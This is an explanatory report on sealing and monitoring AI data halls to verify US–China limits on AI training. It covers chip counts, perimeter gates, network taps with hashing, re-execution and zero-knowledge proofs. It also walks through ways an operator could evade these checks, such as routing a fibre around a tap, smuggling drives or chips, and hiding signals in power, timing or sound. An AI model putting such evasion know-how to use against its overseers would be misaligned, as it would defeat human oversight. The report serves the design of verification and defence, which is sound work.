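# Sealed data halls: containing and monitoring AI compute at the level of the building

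## What it means to seal a data hall

A sealed data hall is a room of AI computers whose doors, walls, cables and pipes an outside party monitors to check that the owner is keeping to an agreement on AI. The idea comes from research on how rival states, usually the United States and China, could limit the training or use of the most powerful AI systems without having to trust each other. AI companies also have an interest in this. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools.

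Researchers disagree about where to do the checking. Some would watch the building and count the chips in it. Others would seal the hall tightly enough that an outsider can check the data links through its walls. A third group would place the controls closer to the chip, in the rack or on the processor. All of them start from the same facts about what a hall contains and what must pass in and out of it.

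### From server to campus

The basic unit of AI compute is the AI chip, a processor that does the arithmetic of modern AI. In training, chips adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests.

Chips sit in servers, and servers sit in cabinets called racks. AMD's blueprint for AI clusters, *Reference Cluster Design Architecture* (2025), describes clusters of 1,024 to 8,192 chips, with eight chips per server. At four servers to a rack, the largest cluster's 1,024 servers would fill 256 racks. A pod is a group of racks joined by fast links. A data hall is one room that holds racks with their power and cooling, and a campus is a site with several data-centre buildings, each of which may contain several halls.

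Two networks run between the racks. The back-end network carries the heavy traffic between chips, especially during training. The front-end network carries requests in and answers out, and occasionally a new copy of a model. The hall also holds a lot of storage. AMD lists at least 1.6 terabytes of local storage, plus separate systems for bulk, scratch and archive data.

### What crosses the walls

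The operator, called the prover in technical papers, owns and runs the hall and has to show compliance. The verifier checks compliance, and its staff on site are called inspectors. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plans for the worst case, in which each party is a government working with all its domestic companies. The operator wants to run forbidden work unseen, and the verifier wants to steal the operator's weights, code and training data. The boundary therefore has to protect both parties, because neither will sign an agreement that protects only the other.

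No working hall is fully closed. Technicians come in to replace failed parts, customers send requests, and nearly all the electricity that enters has to leave as heat.

| What crosses | How someone could abuse it | What could watch it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Carry out a chip or a storage drive; rewire a monitoring device | Identity checks, escorts, cameras on the equipment that visitors touch |
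| Parts | Bring in undeclared chips inside a replacement server; remove good chips as "failed" ones | Inspection at the gate, serial-number records |
| Data | Bring in new weights or training data; link the hall to others for joint training; leak secrets | Devices that copy the traffic, limits on link speed, one-way links |
| Electricity | Run undeclared machines; send a signal by varying the power draw | Power meters, filters on the supply |
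| Cooling | Hide objects or cables in ducts; send a signal through vibration or heat | Grilles, flow and temperature sensors, microphones |

The usual instrument for data links is the network tap, which copies the traffic on a link so that someone can record or check it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the cost of taps on the links to the outside world at under 0.01 percent of the data centre's upfront cost, and finds that tapping the internal links is harder. A data diode, by contrast, physically limits data to travelling in one direction.

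Electricity and cooling matter because variations in them can carry a message. A covert channel is any unapproved path by which information crosses the boundary, such as a server's hum getting louder and softer in a pattern. Cankaya proposes that the verifier install sensors for suspicious radio and acoustic signals, and that these sensors send out only an alarm. Electricity and cooling also provide evidence of computing activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the US research organisation RAND, proposes power meters and similar sensors as one layer of verification. Their readings help estimate how much computing a hall could have done, and the operator's declared work has to add up to that total.

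### Keeping an old count valid

The vocabulary of seals comes from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors have long had to monitor material without being on site all year. Containment means the walls, doors, enclosures and seals that make it difficult to move items undetected. Surveillance means the cameras and sensors that record what happens at or inside the containment. A tamper-evident seal breaks or changes when someone opens what it closes, so the next inspector can tell, but it does not stop anyone from entering.

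These devices help maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that an earlier inspection result still holds. Suppose inspectors count 8,192 chips on 1 March, seal the doors and leave cameras running. On 1 June they find every seal intact and no gap in the video, so they can rely on the March count without opening a rack. If a camera at the loading bay had failed for six hours in April, someone could have moved chips in or out by van without being recorded, and the inspectors would have to recount at least a random sample.

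The method is cheap because the expensive inspection happens only once, but anything missed in that inspection stays missed. If the operator hid a cable under the floor before the seals went on, checking the seals will not expose it, even if they are perfect. Safeguards therefore include design information verification, in which the verifier checks that the operator built the facility and uses it as declared. They can also include portal monitoring, as at missile plants under arms-control treaties, where the verifier permanently inspects what passes through the gates and also watches the perimeter.

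Cankaya considers full assurance against tampering by a highly capable state unlikely in the near future, so the design does not rely on seals alone. It assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards watch the equipment for as long as it runs.

### When a cheater is deterred

If the wall had to stop every conceivable attack by a state, the project would be close to hopeless. Most designs settle for less. They assume a covert adversary, an operator who will cheat only if it expects to escape notice. Cankaya takes the concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell and states the condition as an inequality. Cheating is deterred when

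*p × C > G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the gain from cheating.

If an operator would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if exposed, the chance of detection must exceed 10 percent to deter it. At 5 percent, the expected loss is only 5, so cheating is still worthwhile. At 20 percent, the expected loss is 20, so a verifier who misses four violations in five can still deter the operator.

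The verifier's chance of detecting a scheme at least once rises with the number of acts the scheme requires. If a forbidden project takes 100 separate acts and random checks catch each with a chance of 1 percent, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With a 0.1 percent chance per act, it falls to about 9.5 percent, just short of what the example needs. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent. Cankaya concedes that an operator can weaken that assumption by building a replica of the monitoring system and rehearsing in secret until an attack works every time. The reply is that the attack would still have to defeat all the layers at once, on every attempt. This offers some protection against a project that needs daily cheating, but less against one that only needs to smuggle a single drive.

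Errors also weaken deterrence, because the verifier cannot tell from a failed check whether the operator cheated or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. If the operator can explain away half of all detections, a 12 percent chance of detection deters only as much as a 6 percent chance. But the verifier cannot treat every failed check as a breach. Cankaya expects a mature system to screen millions of workloads a day. At five million checks a day, an accidental error rate of one in a million would produce five false alarms. The two sides therefore need a procedure that requires more disclosure at each step and ends in a finding of either technical error or malice, but nobody has written one for AI that both sides accept.

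The inequality also implies that deterrence fails when the gain from cheating exceeds the loss from exposure, because the probability of detection cannot exceed 1. If the gain is 150 and the loss is 100, even certain detection would not deter cheating. A government that believed a secret lead in AI would be decisive might see its position that way. A government willing to expel the inspectors is acting openly, and against it the monitored hall provides only a warning.

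### Four rules, and what each needs from the wall

"Sealing the hall" could serve at least four different rules, and a boundary that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

The least demanding purpose of a seal is to keep declared chips in place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech version in which inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to ensure that the chips do not leave. Inspectors need to detect hardware leaving the hall, but they do not need to know what the chips compute or what data travels through the cables. The count is only useful if somebody also tracks chips from the factory onward, because inspectors would not notice the absence of a chip that was never declared.

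To enforce a ban on undeclared chips and storage, inspectors must instead look for objects that should not be in the hall, and these can be much smaller. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up one terabyte. That would fit in the 1.6 terabytes AMD gives as the minimum for local storage, and a single drive in a technician's bag could hold it. Checks at the gate therefore have to catch small items coming in, and the first inspection has to find any that are already inside.

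If the agreement allows only approved models to run, guards and cameras contribute almost nothing directly, because an approved and an unapproved model can run on the same chips in the same racks. The verifier needs evidence about the work itself. Cankaya would record the traffic and give the verifier only hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit the operator to a record without revealing it. The verifier could later pick records at random for re-execution, which means running the declared computations again to see whether they give the recorded outputs. Physical security still has a supporting role, because the tap that records the traffic would miss anything routed around it. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch, and argues that a system able to detect it could also detect unapproved models and covert training.

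Restricting the data links might be enough to enforce a rule against undeclared training. Chips that train together have to exchange gradients, the corrections by which they update the weights, and these contain far more data than text answers. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else, which can carry text but is too slow for gradients. The size of the enclosure is crucial, however. If a hall of 8,192 chips had the same slow link to the outside, it could not join efficiently in a training run with other halls, but the chips inside could still train together. To stop that, the verifier would need smaller enclosures within the hall or some account of what the chips did with their time.

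A training ban also applies outside sealed halls. Baker and colleagues distinguish three problems: checking that declared uses comply, checking that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and checking that nobody has hidden data centres. Sealing a hall can help with the first two for that hall, but it provides no evidence about buildings the inspectors don't know about.

### Why draw the boundary at the room

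The main attraction of sealing a data hall is that the rooms and the chips already exist. Putting trustworthy monitors inside chips would require new hardware, with lead times of years, and Cankaya considers it an unsolved problem to prove that nobody sabotaged an advanced chip in its supply chain. An American inspector has little reason to believe what a Chinese-supplied chip reports about itself, and vice versa. In a guarded room, inspectors have to confirm that the right devices are installed and correctly wired, but they do not have to examine the silicon. Each side relies on digital devices it made itself and on simple analog parts that both can inspect, so the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Cankaya wants such a retrofit to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

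Scher and Thiergart argue more broadly that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips at once if governments were willing to admit them. That willingness is a lot to assume, though every scheme that operates inside a rival's data centre depends on it to some degree.

The verifier of a sealed hall gives up seeing inside it. A hall with every chip at full load looks much the same from outside whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Power readings might help to distinguish the two, but Scher and Thiergart think this is probably difficult if a state is trying to prevent it, unless the verifier also gets temporary access to the code. Security features on the chip offer the most transparency into its use. Baker and colleagues judge that these features could ultimately leave the smallest margins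 of error, but also warn that they have severe security problems and that insecure chips may need replacing. The choice is roughly between coarse evidence soon and finer evidence later, though Cankaya, for example, tries to combine a guarded building with instruments on the links inside it.

### What exists so far

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly reported trying this on a whole hall. The known pilots are rack-scale. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team (specialists who attack a system to find its faults) controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves. A rack-scale trial mostly tests the instruments,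 so it doesn't establish whether guards, gates and seals would secure a room with hundreds of racks and frequent repairs.

For now, the practical alternative to sealing a data hall may be shutting it down. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A hall that draws almost no power is fairly easy to check, and better verification tools would allow it to be turned back on.

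The evidence on whether a running hall could be sealed well enough is indirect. It consists of analogies from nuclear safeguards, missile plants and secure government buildings, and measurements from physics and ordinary data-centre operations. The proposals are design studies. Cankaya offers a draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or seriously stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the approaches they cover to need years of research. Cankaya, Scher and Thiergart also wrote from the same institute, so their agreement on the value of physical access is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

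## The case for watching the building and counting the chips

The case for physical inspection is that inspectors could do it with existing tools. They can recognise AI chips, count them, and check three months later that they are still there, without needing a new kind of processor or reading the operator's code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has produced two detailed proposals, the report by Scher and Thiergart and a later draft treaty.

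Methods that let a chip report its own location will take longer. The chip would prove its identity with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device pass for that chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a state with physical access to the chips, and they estimate that secure replacements are at least two years away.

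Inspection also exposes fewer secrets than checking the work itself, because a camera pointed at a rack doesn't record the operator's code or model weights. Re-execution requires access to both, and Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures a government might guard them as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

### Counts, cameras and gates

Each state first declares which data centres house AI chips and how many they hold, and a regulator keeps this register up to date. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips, using each chip's unique identifier.

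A small sample can catch a large theft. Suppose an operator has secretly removed 400 chips from a hall of 8,192, or about 5 percent. If inspectors check for 60 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − 0.951⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If only 17 chips are gone, the chance falls to about 12 percent. This assumes the operator can't fill the gaps with convincing dummies, and Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not hold up against a determined adversary.

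Cameras and gates keep the count valid between visits. The inspectors would probably install their own cameras and aim them at the chips to record anyone removing, adding or modifying one. The cameras could also show someone rewiring the links between groups of chips. Everything that enters or leaves would go through perimeter gates that both sides monitor. START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, set the precedent with its own rules for continuous monitoring. Inspectors could also compare the hall's power draw with what the declared chips should use, although a mix of old and new chips makes this difficult.

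Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this perimeter and gate monitoring as high, meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle. They expect that states could design and implement it in under two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras, which would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them. They also rate the feasibility of chip counts as high, and expect that states could design and implement them in under one year.

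These ratings are expert judgements that assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The gate rating covers only the theft of chips. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be much harder to confirm that a data centre can prevent the theft of a model's weights.

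### A cap on chips outside the hall

Counting the chips in a declared hall means little if the owner can run as many as it likes elsewhere, so the second MIRI proposal limits what may exist outside declared halls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²².

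Each country would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s fill two eight-chip servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. A third server in the same building would break the rule, and so would smaller groups of chips in different places working together over a network. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. The owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

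The draft also includes rules meant to prevent the usual excuses for a missing chip. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days, listing serial numbers where available. Before moving any chips, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the coalition had certified its destruction, so an operator could not write off a missing chip as scrap.

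Under the cap, the presence of 400 chips in a warehouse is itself a violation, so inspectors who find them don't have to show what the chips had been computing. Guards at the perimeter of a declared hall therefore need to stop people from removing enough chips to matter, and the draft's figures allow a rough estimate of how many that is. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level, assuming that the chips run at half their peak speed in an 8-bit number format. They also estimate how easily authorities could find each cluster.

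| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Starts to become difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

At these speeds, a cheater would need about 390 H100s to finish a banned run within a month. If that many were missing from one hall, inspectors who sampled 60 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. Spreading the theft over several halls would not help much. If the operator took 20 chips from each of 20 halls of that size, and inspectors checked 60 chips in every hall, the chance of finding at least one missing chip would still be about 95 percent.

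### Whether the cap is too low

One objection is that 16 chips are far too few to build a dangerous model. When the draft appeared, one estimate put the largest training runs at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Sixteen H100s would need between 1,000 and 2,000 years to do that many, depending on the number format, and they lack the memory for a frontier training run. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 chips would need 25 to 50 years to produce an equivalent model. A higher cap would also affect fewer universities and small firms.

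MIRI replies that the agreement has to enforce a much lower limit. The draft's limits are measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that they should be conservative because nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would need. A cluster of 64 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in six months, while a cluster of 16 would take two years.

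Better algorithms would also make the same number of operations more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than six years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match what takes 5 × 10²⁶ today. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, and Scher and colleagues say the cap might have to fall to eight chips.

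The disagreement is mostly about the training limit, since the cap follows from it. The objection has some force, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025 without causing a catastrophe. The draft accepts this drawback to leave a margin for error. It does not set the cap below 16, partly because smaller clusters are harder to find.

### Lessons from earlier treaties

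Past treaties offer some support for continuous monitoring, though only by analogy. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) examines earlier inspection regimes using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The paper, which came out of a two-day research sprint, distinguishes treaty parties that inspect each other from institutional inspectors, who work for an international body.

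Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as treaty parties inspecting each other. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, keeps cameras and seals at declared facilities. The ratio describes what negotiators chose and doesn't show that remote monitoring caught more cheating. They also report the ratio without the underlying counts, so it is hard to tell how much it depends on a few large organisations.

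The finding is an awkward fit for a treaty built around two rivals, because 95 percent of the bilateral treaties in the database rely on the parties to inspect each other, and remote monitoring is rare under that arrangement. The MIRI draft mixes the two models, with a technical body coordinating the work and American and Chinese inspectors carrying out much of it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international inspectorate. They would also put continuous monitoring first, including data from power grids and chip exports, and use on-site inspection mainly as a backstop, which supports always-on cameras more than frequent visits by inspectors.

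Their warning about inspectors' pay may favour counting chips. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that had to judge whether a training run was dangerous would have to compete with those companies for engineers. Checking serial numbers and watching a gate requires less specialised skills.

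Arms-control specialists also question how good the monitoring has to be. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) argues that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. Governments struggle to dismiss the worst possibilities when a technology is very consequential, and uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can then encourage damaging choices. Panda notes that the IAEA tries to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time to matter. Monitoring of a data hall might similarly aim to detect the loss of a few hundred chips, even if an exceptionally skilled operation could still remove a few. Panda adds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, which is a reason not to delay an agreement until the monitoring is perfect.

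This advice is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the 16-chip cap. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could kill everyone. They point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. They consider a similar failure with AI unacceptable, so they think the standard has to be set by the worst case. A government that finds this too pessimistic could accept a looser perimeter, but it would probably also want a higher cap.

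### Undeclared sites and unseen work

Undeclared sites are a serious gap. Scher and Thiergart think a state that had 5,000 AI chips could probably hide a cluster of them. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That power draw alone would not stand out, because about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Some high-performance chips can also run on ordinary air cooling.

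Their concern was that a state could link 20 such clusters into one large training run. Even if this cost 30 percent more than training at one site, a state could afford it. Under the later draft's stricter limit, it would not need to link them, because one cluster of 5,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in less than two and a half days. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's report, close monitoring of large halls also gives cheaters a reason to use smaller ones. MIRI's later *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses runs spread across several sites.

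For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from production to the hall. Existing chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If authorities failed to find 1 percent of the lower figure, the missing 1,000 chips could complete a banned training run in 12 days. The draft therefore adds sales records, intelligence work, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites, which matter at least as much to its success as the guards at declared halls.

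The other limit is that cameras inside the declared hall show that the chips are present but not what they compute. Scher and colleagues concede that watching the perimeter gives only "some clues", from power draw, heat and network traffic. For reasonable assurance, they would combine several methods, such as cameras and inspectors inside the hall, controls on the chips, and re-running declared work. If the available methods could not rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved monitoring would confirm that they stayed off.

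## The case for sealing the hall so that its data links can be checked

Switching the chips off is a drastic response to not knowing what they compute. Another group of researchers would let the hall run and check what passes through its cables. They reason that forbidden work does a cheater little good until the results leave the hall. An operator who secretly trained a banned model there would still have to get the model's weights or its answers out. If walls and guards leave a few cables as the only way out, and instruments record everything on those cables, the verifier can ask the operator to explain any part of the traffic.

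The fullest version of this idea is Cankaya's working draft of June 2026. It is a design study, and nobody has built the whole system, but some of its parts have precedents. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap and timestamp its network traffic, and arms-control researchers have built equipment that measures a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only a yes or a no.

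Cankaya has in mind rules that could not be enforced by counting chips. For example, developers might have to register every model and get approval before running it, or keep a model's written reasoning readable to humans. Governments might also ban uses such as fraud or help with weapons. Knowing how much computing went into training would do little to show whether anyone was following these rules. The design therefore captures enough evidence to identify every forward pass, which is a single run of a model's calculation.

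### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns any digital record into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. A common type produces 32 bytes, whether the record is a one-line question or a whole film. The same record always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a long record from its hash, or to find a second record with the same hash.

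Hashing lets the operator commit to a record without showing it. Suppose the verifier receives the hash of Tuesday's traffic on Tuesday, while the traffic itself stays in the operator's building. The hash reveals nothing about the content. If the verifier asks in October to check that traffic, the operator has to produce the original on site, because an edited version would have a different hash.

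The hashes have to come from a device that the operator doesn't control, because otherwise the operator could leave out traffic it wants to hide. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes network taps on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. In the June draft, the taps have fixed circuits and run no software, which leaves an attacker very little to hack.

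### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request enters a pod over the front-end network, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap receives both, mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and technicians' logins. It cannot detect where one request ends and the next begins. It divides the stream into groups of data packets, hashes each group and sends out the hashes. It omits timestamps because a compromised tap could hide a message in their last digits. Instead, the operator and the verifier each record when a hash arrives.

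The operator keeps its own copy of the traffic, calculates the same hashes from it and confirms that the tap sent out only those hashes. The operator also writes a manifest listing what each stretch of traffic contained. For example, it might declare in one entry that a range of hashes covers the answer to a particular request. The verifier treats the manifest as a claim to test.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and a few of them cover the contract summary. The challenge travels through a data diode into an isolated room inside the operator's facility. The room might hold as few as three racks of servers. The operator has to supply the original traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the model version and the number of requests that the chips processed together.

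The room contains at least three separate computer systems, including one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party supplies. Each system reassembles the request and the answer, checks them against the hashes and runs the declared model again. If the model produces the recorded summary, the declaration holds, although reproducing the output exactly takes some care. Screening software then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the agreement allows this use.

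The systems compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless the results match. If they find nothing suspicious, the verifier gets back only the hashes it asked about. If they find suspicious data, the output can identify its hashes. The contract itself stays in the building.

If a banned model had written the summary, the approved model would probably not reproduce the text at the re-execution step. If the operator had sent out the banned model's weights, they would appear as a large block of traffic that no declared work explained. The verifier can also screen old traffic again with newer software, so a cheater has to guess what future software will detect.

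This works only if the verifier can explain nearly all the data that leaves the hall. Cankaya is unsure how practical that is, because much of the front-end traffic has nothing to do with training or inference. The operator could hide data in any unexplained traffic that the verifier tolerated.

### How many records to check

The number of checks does not have to grow with the size of the hall. The arithmetic is the same as for random chip counts, provided that each check always recognises a violation. Cankaya gives these figures:

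| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% break the rules | Chance of detection if 0.1% break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A tiny share can still be a large number of requests. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checks 3,000 of them and finds no violations, it can be 95 percent confident that violations make up less than 0.1 percent of the total. But that could still be up to 17 million violations a day. If the verifier checked 3,000 requests a day for 100 days and found no violations, the upper limit would fall to about 170,000 a day.

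Sampling therefore works well against a forbidden project that needs a lot of computing, but very poorly against a single question about making a nerve agent. Cankaya asks other researchers how much hidden use would matter, because the answer would determine how many checks are enough.

### Why the two sides need no common chip

For three decades, arms-control researchers have tried to build electronics that two rival states could both trust. According to Cankaya, they have failed with all but extremely simple chips. Someone can sabotage a chip just by changing how dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, are distributed during manufacturing. This adds no circuitry and leaves the layout unchanged, so the sabotage is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

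Each side would therefore trust only its own computers, and both would receive the same signals. The data travels as light through glass fibres. In the simplest splitters, the glass cores of two fibres are fused so that light from one continues into both. The splitter contains no logic, and an inspector can check it with a microscope.

The verifier relies on the tap, so the operator worries that it might leak secrets. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out, which the operator compares with its own hashes. The tap could still hide a signal in the timing or wavelength of the light, so the operator's device converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light with different timing. But the operator could alter the hashes at this step, so a second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that nothing has changed.

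Re-execution needs powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. In the isolated room, a small, simple computer therefore sends the AI chip the request but not the recorded answer, then compares the chip's output with that answer itself. Without the recorded answer, a sabotaged chip can pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

The room is still the most sensitive part of the design for the operator, because the verifier's programmable machines handle model weights and customer data there. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. In a later update, Cankaya says the June version is already outdated, partly because zero-knowledge proofs look closer to practical use than it assumed. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The operator could use one to prove that a particular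 model produced a recorded answer, without any of the verifier's machines needing to see the text.

These proofs are slow. One system takes about 13 minutes on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Checking only a random sample of passes makes the proofs more practical, since 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 a day, well above the 3,000 checks in the table. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs. Standard versions hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, which a company may also want to keep secret.

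### What the guards still have to do

Cryptography cannot establish that the tapped link is the only way to reach the chips. If someone ran an extra fibre around the tap, the official records would still look correct. Disabling the tap would be easier to notice, because the hashes would stop arriving unless the operator replaced them with forged ones that could pass later challenges.

For this reason, Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite and divides the equipment and activity in the building as follows:

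| How the two sides treat it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| They monitor it continuously | People entering or leaving, and the devices they touch; suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers; the cables of the taps and sensors; the outer perimeter |
| They inspect random samples | Splitters, diodes and other analog parts; the verifier's analog sensors; evidence of who made each device; any tamper-evident seals |
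| They never trust it, even after inspection | Digital chips that the side relying on them did not make and assemble at home; software that it neither wrote at home nor can verify mathematically |

Guards have more to protect than under a simple chip count, because a rerouted cable can do as much damage as a missing chip. For inference, Cankaya would put the boundary around a pod of perhaps a few hundred chips. The heavy traffic between chips would stay inside, and mostly text and files would cross the tap. Training needs either a larger boundary, possibly around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster internal links. The draft does not explain how to install the taps and their power supply securely, which is a serious omission because an operator could hide a bypass during construction.

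### Related plans from Oxford and the AI Futures Project

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also starts from pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification will be. It sets out two approaches to "verifiable confidential computing", which means checking a computation while keeping its contents secret. Cankaya's isolated room serves the same purpose. The Oxford report also covers which agreements the parties could verify and the political trade-offs involved, while Cankaya's draft describes the hardware in more detail, down to the fibres and splitters.

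The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* makes similar checks central to Plan A, its recommended plan for the US and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors.

Plan A's compute checks aim to show only that the licensed chips run finished models and do not train new ones, which is a narrower aim than Cankaya's. The plan would remove the back-end network between racks, limit the speed of the front-end network and periodically wipe the servers' memory. Taps and re-execution would check the remaining traffic. Cutting links and limiting speeds requires no access to anyone's data, and it would slow training even if a cheater fooled the taps. Cankaya's pods keep their fast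 internal links, so Cankaya's checks depend more on the recorded traffic.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* assesses which of these methods governments could implement securely with a year's notice. It expresses confidence in removing links and in limiting speeds to 100 kilobits per second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about two and a half years to cross a single link. It rates re-execution as "probably" feasible, but leaves open whether hidden channels could be kept below 1 percent of traffic. Memory wipes may be impractical.

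Amodo has also graded the engineering work that Plan A needs. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports significant progress on the algorithms, but lists secure re-execution servers, reliable tap installation and physical security as "not on track". Nobody had begun attacking the re-execution system to find its faults. These grades make Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one to two years for the technology look optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's author has recommended grants to organisations working on the technology.

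The open-source project *Fides* has built a software version of the tap and spot checks. In its demonstration, a simulated device slipped a training step into periods of inference work. The auditor had about a 46 percent chance of catching it in each period, and caught it in the third. Over ten periods, the chance of catching it at least once would exceed 99.7 percent. The demonstration supports the arithmetic of repeated sampling, but it used synthetic activity data, and no software project can test whether someone installed a tap correctly.

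### Telling a fault from cheating

Cankaya leaves the hardest problem, how to determine why a check failed, largely open. If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the challenge, even though a broken storage drive could look much like destroyed evidence. If re-running the computation gives a different answer, the operator may have declared the wrong model or technical details, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the isolated room disagree, nothing comes out of it and an investigation begins.

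A dishonest verifier could also exploit disagreements in the room by making its machine produce a wrong result. The missing output would then pass one bit of information to the outside. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a tolerable rate of faults. A high limit would give the operator excuses and the verifier a way to leak secrets, but a low one could turn ordinary hardware trouble into a diplomatic incident.

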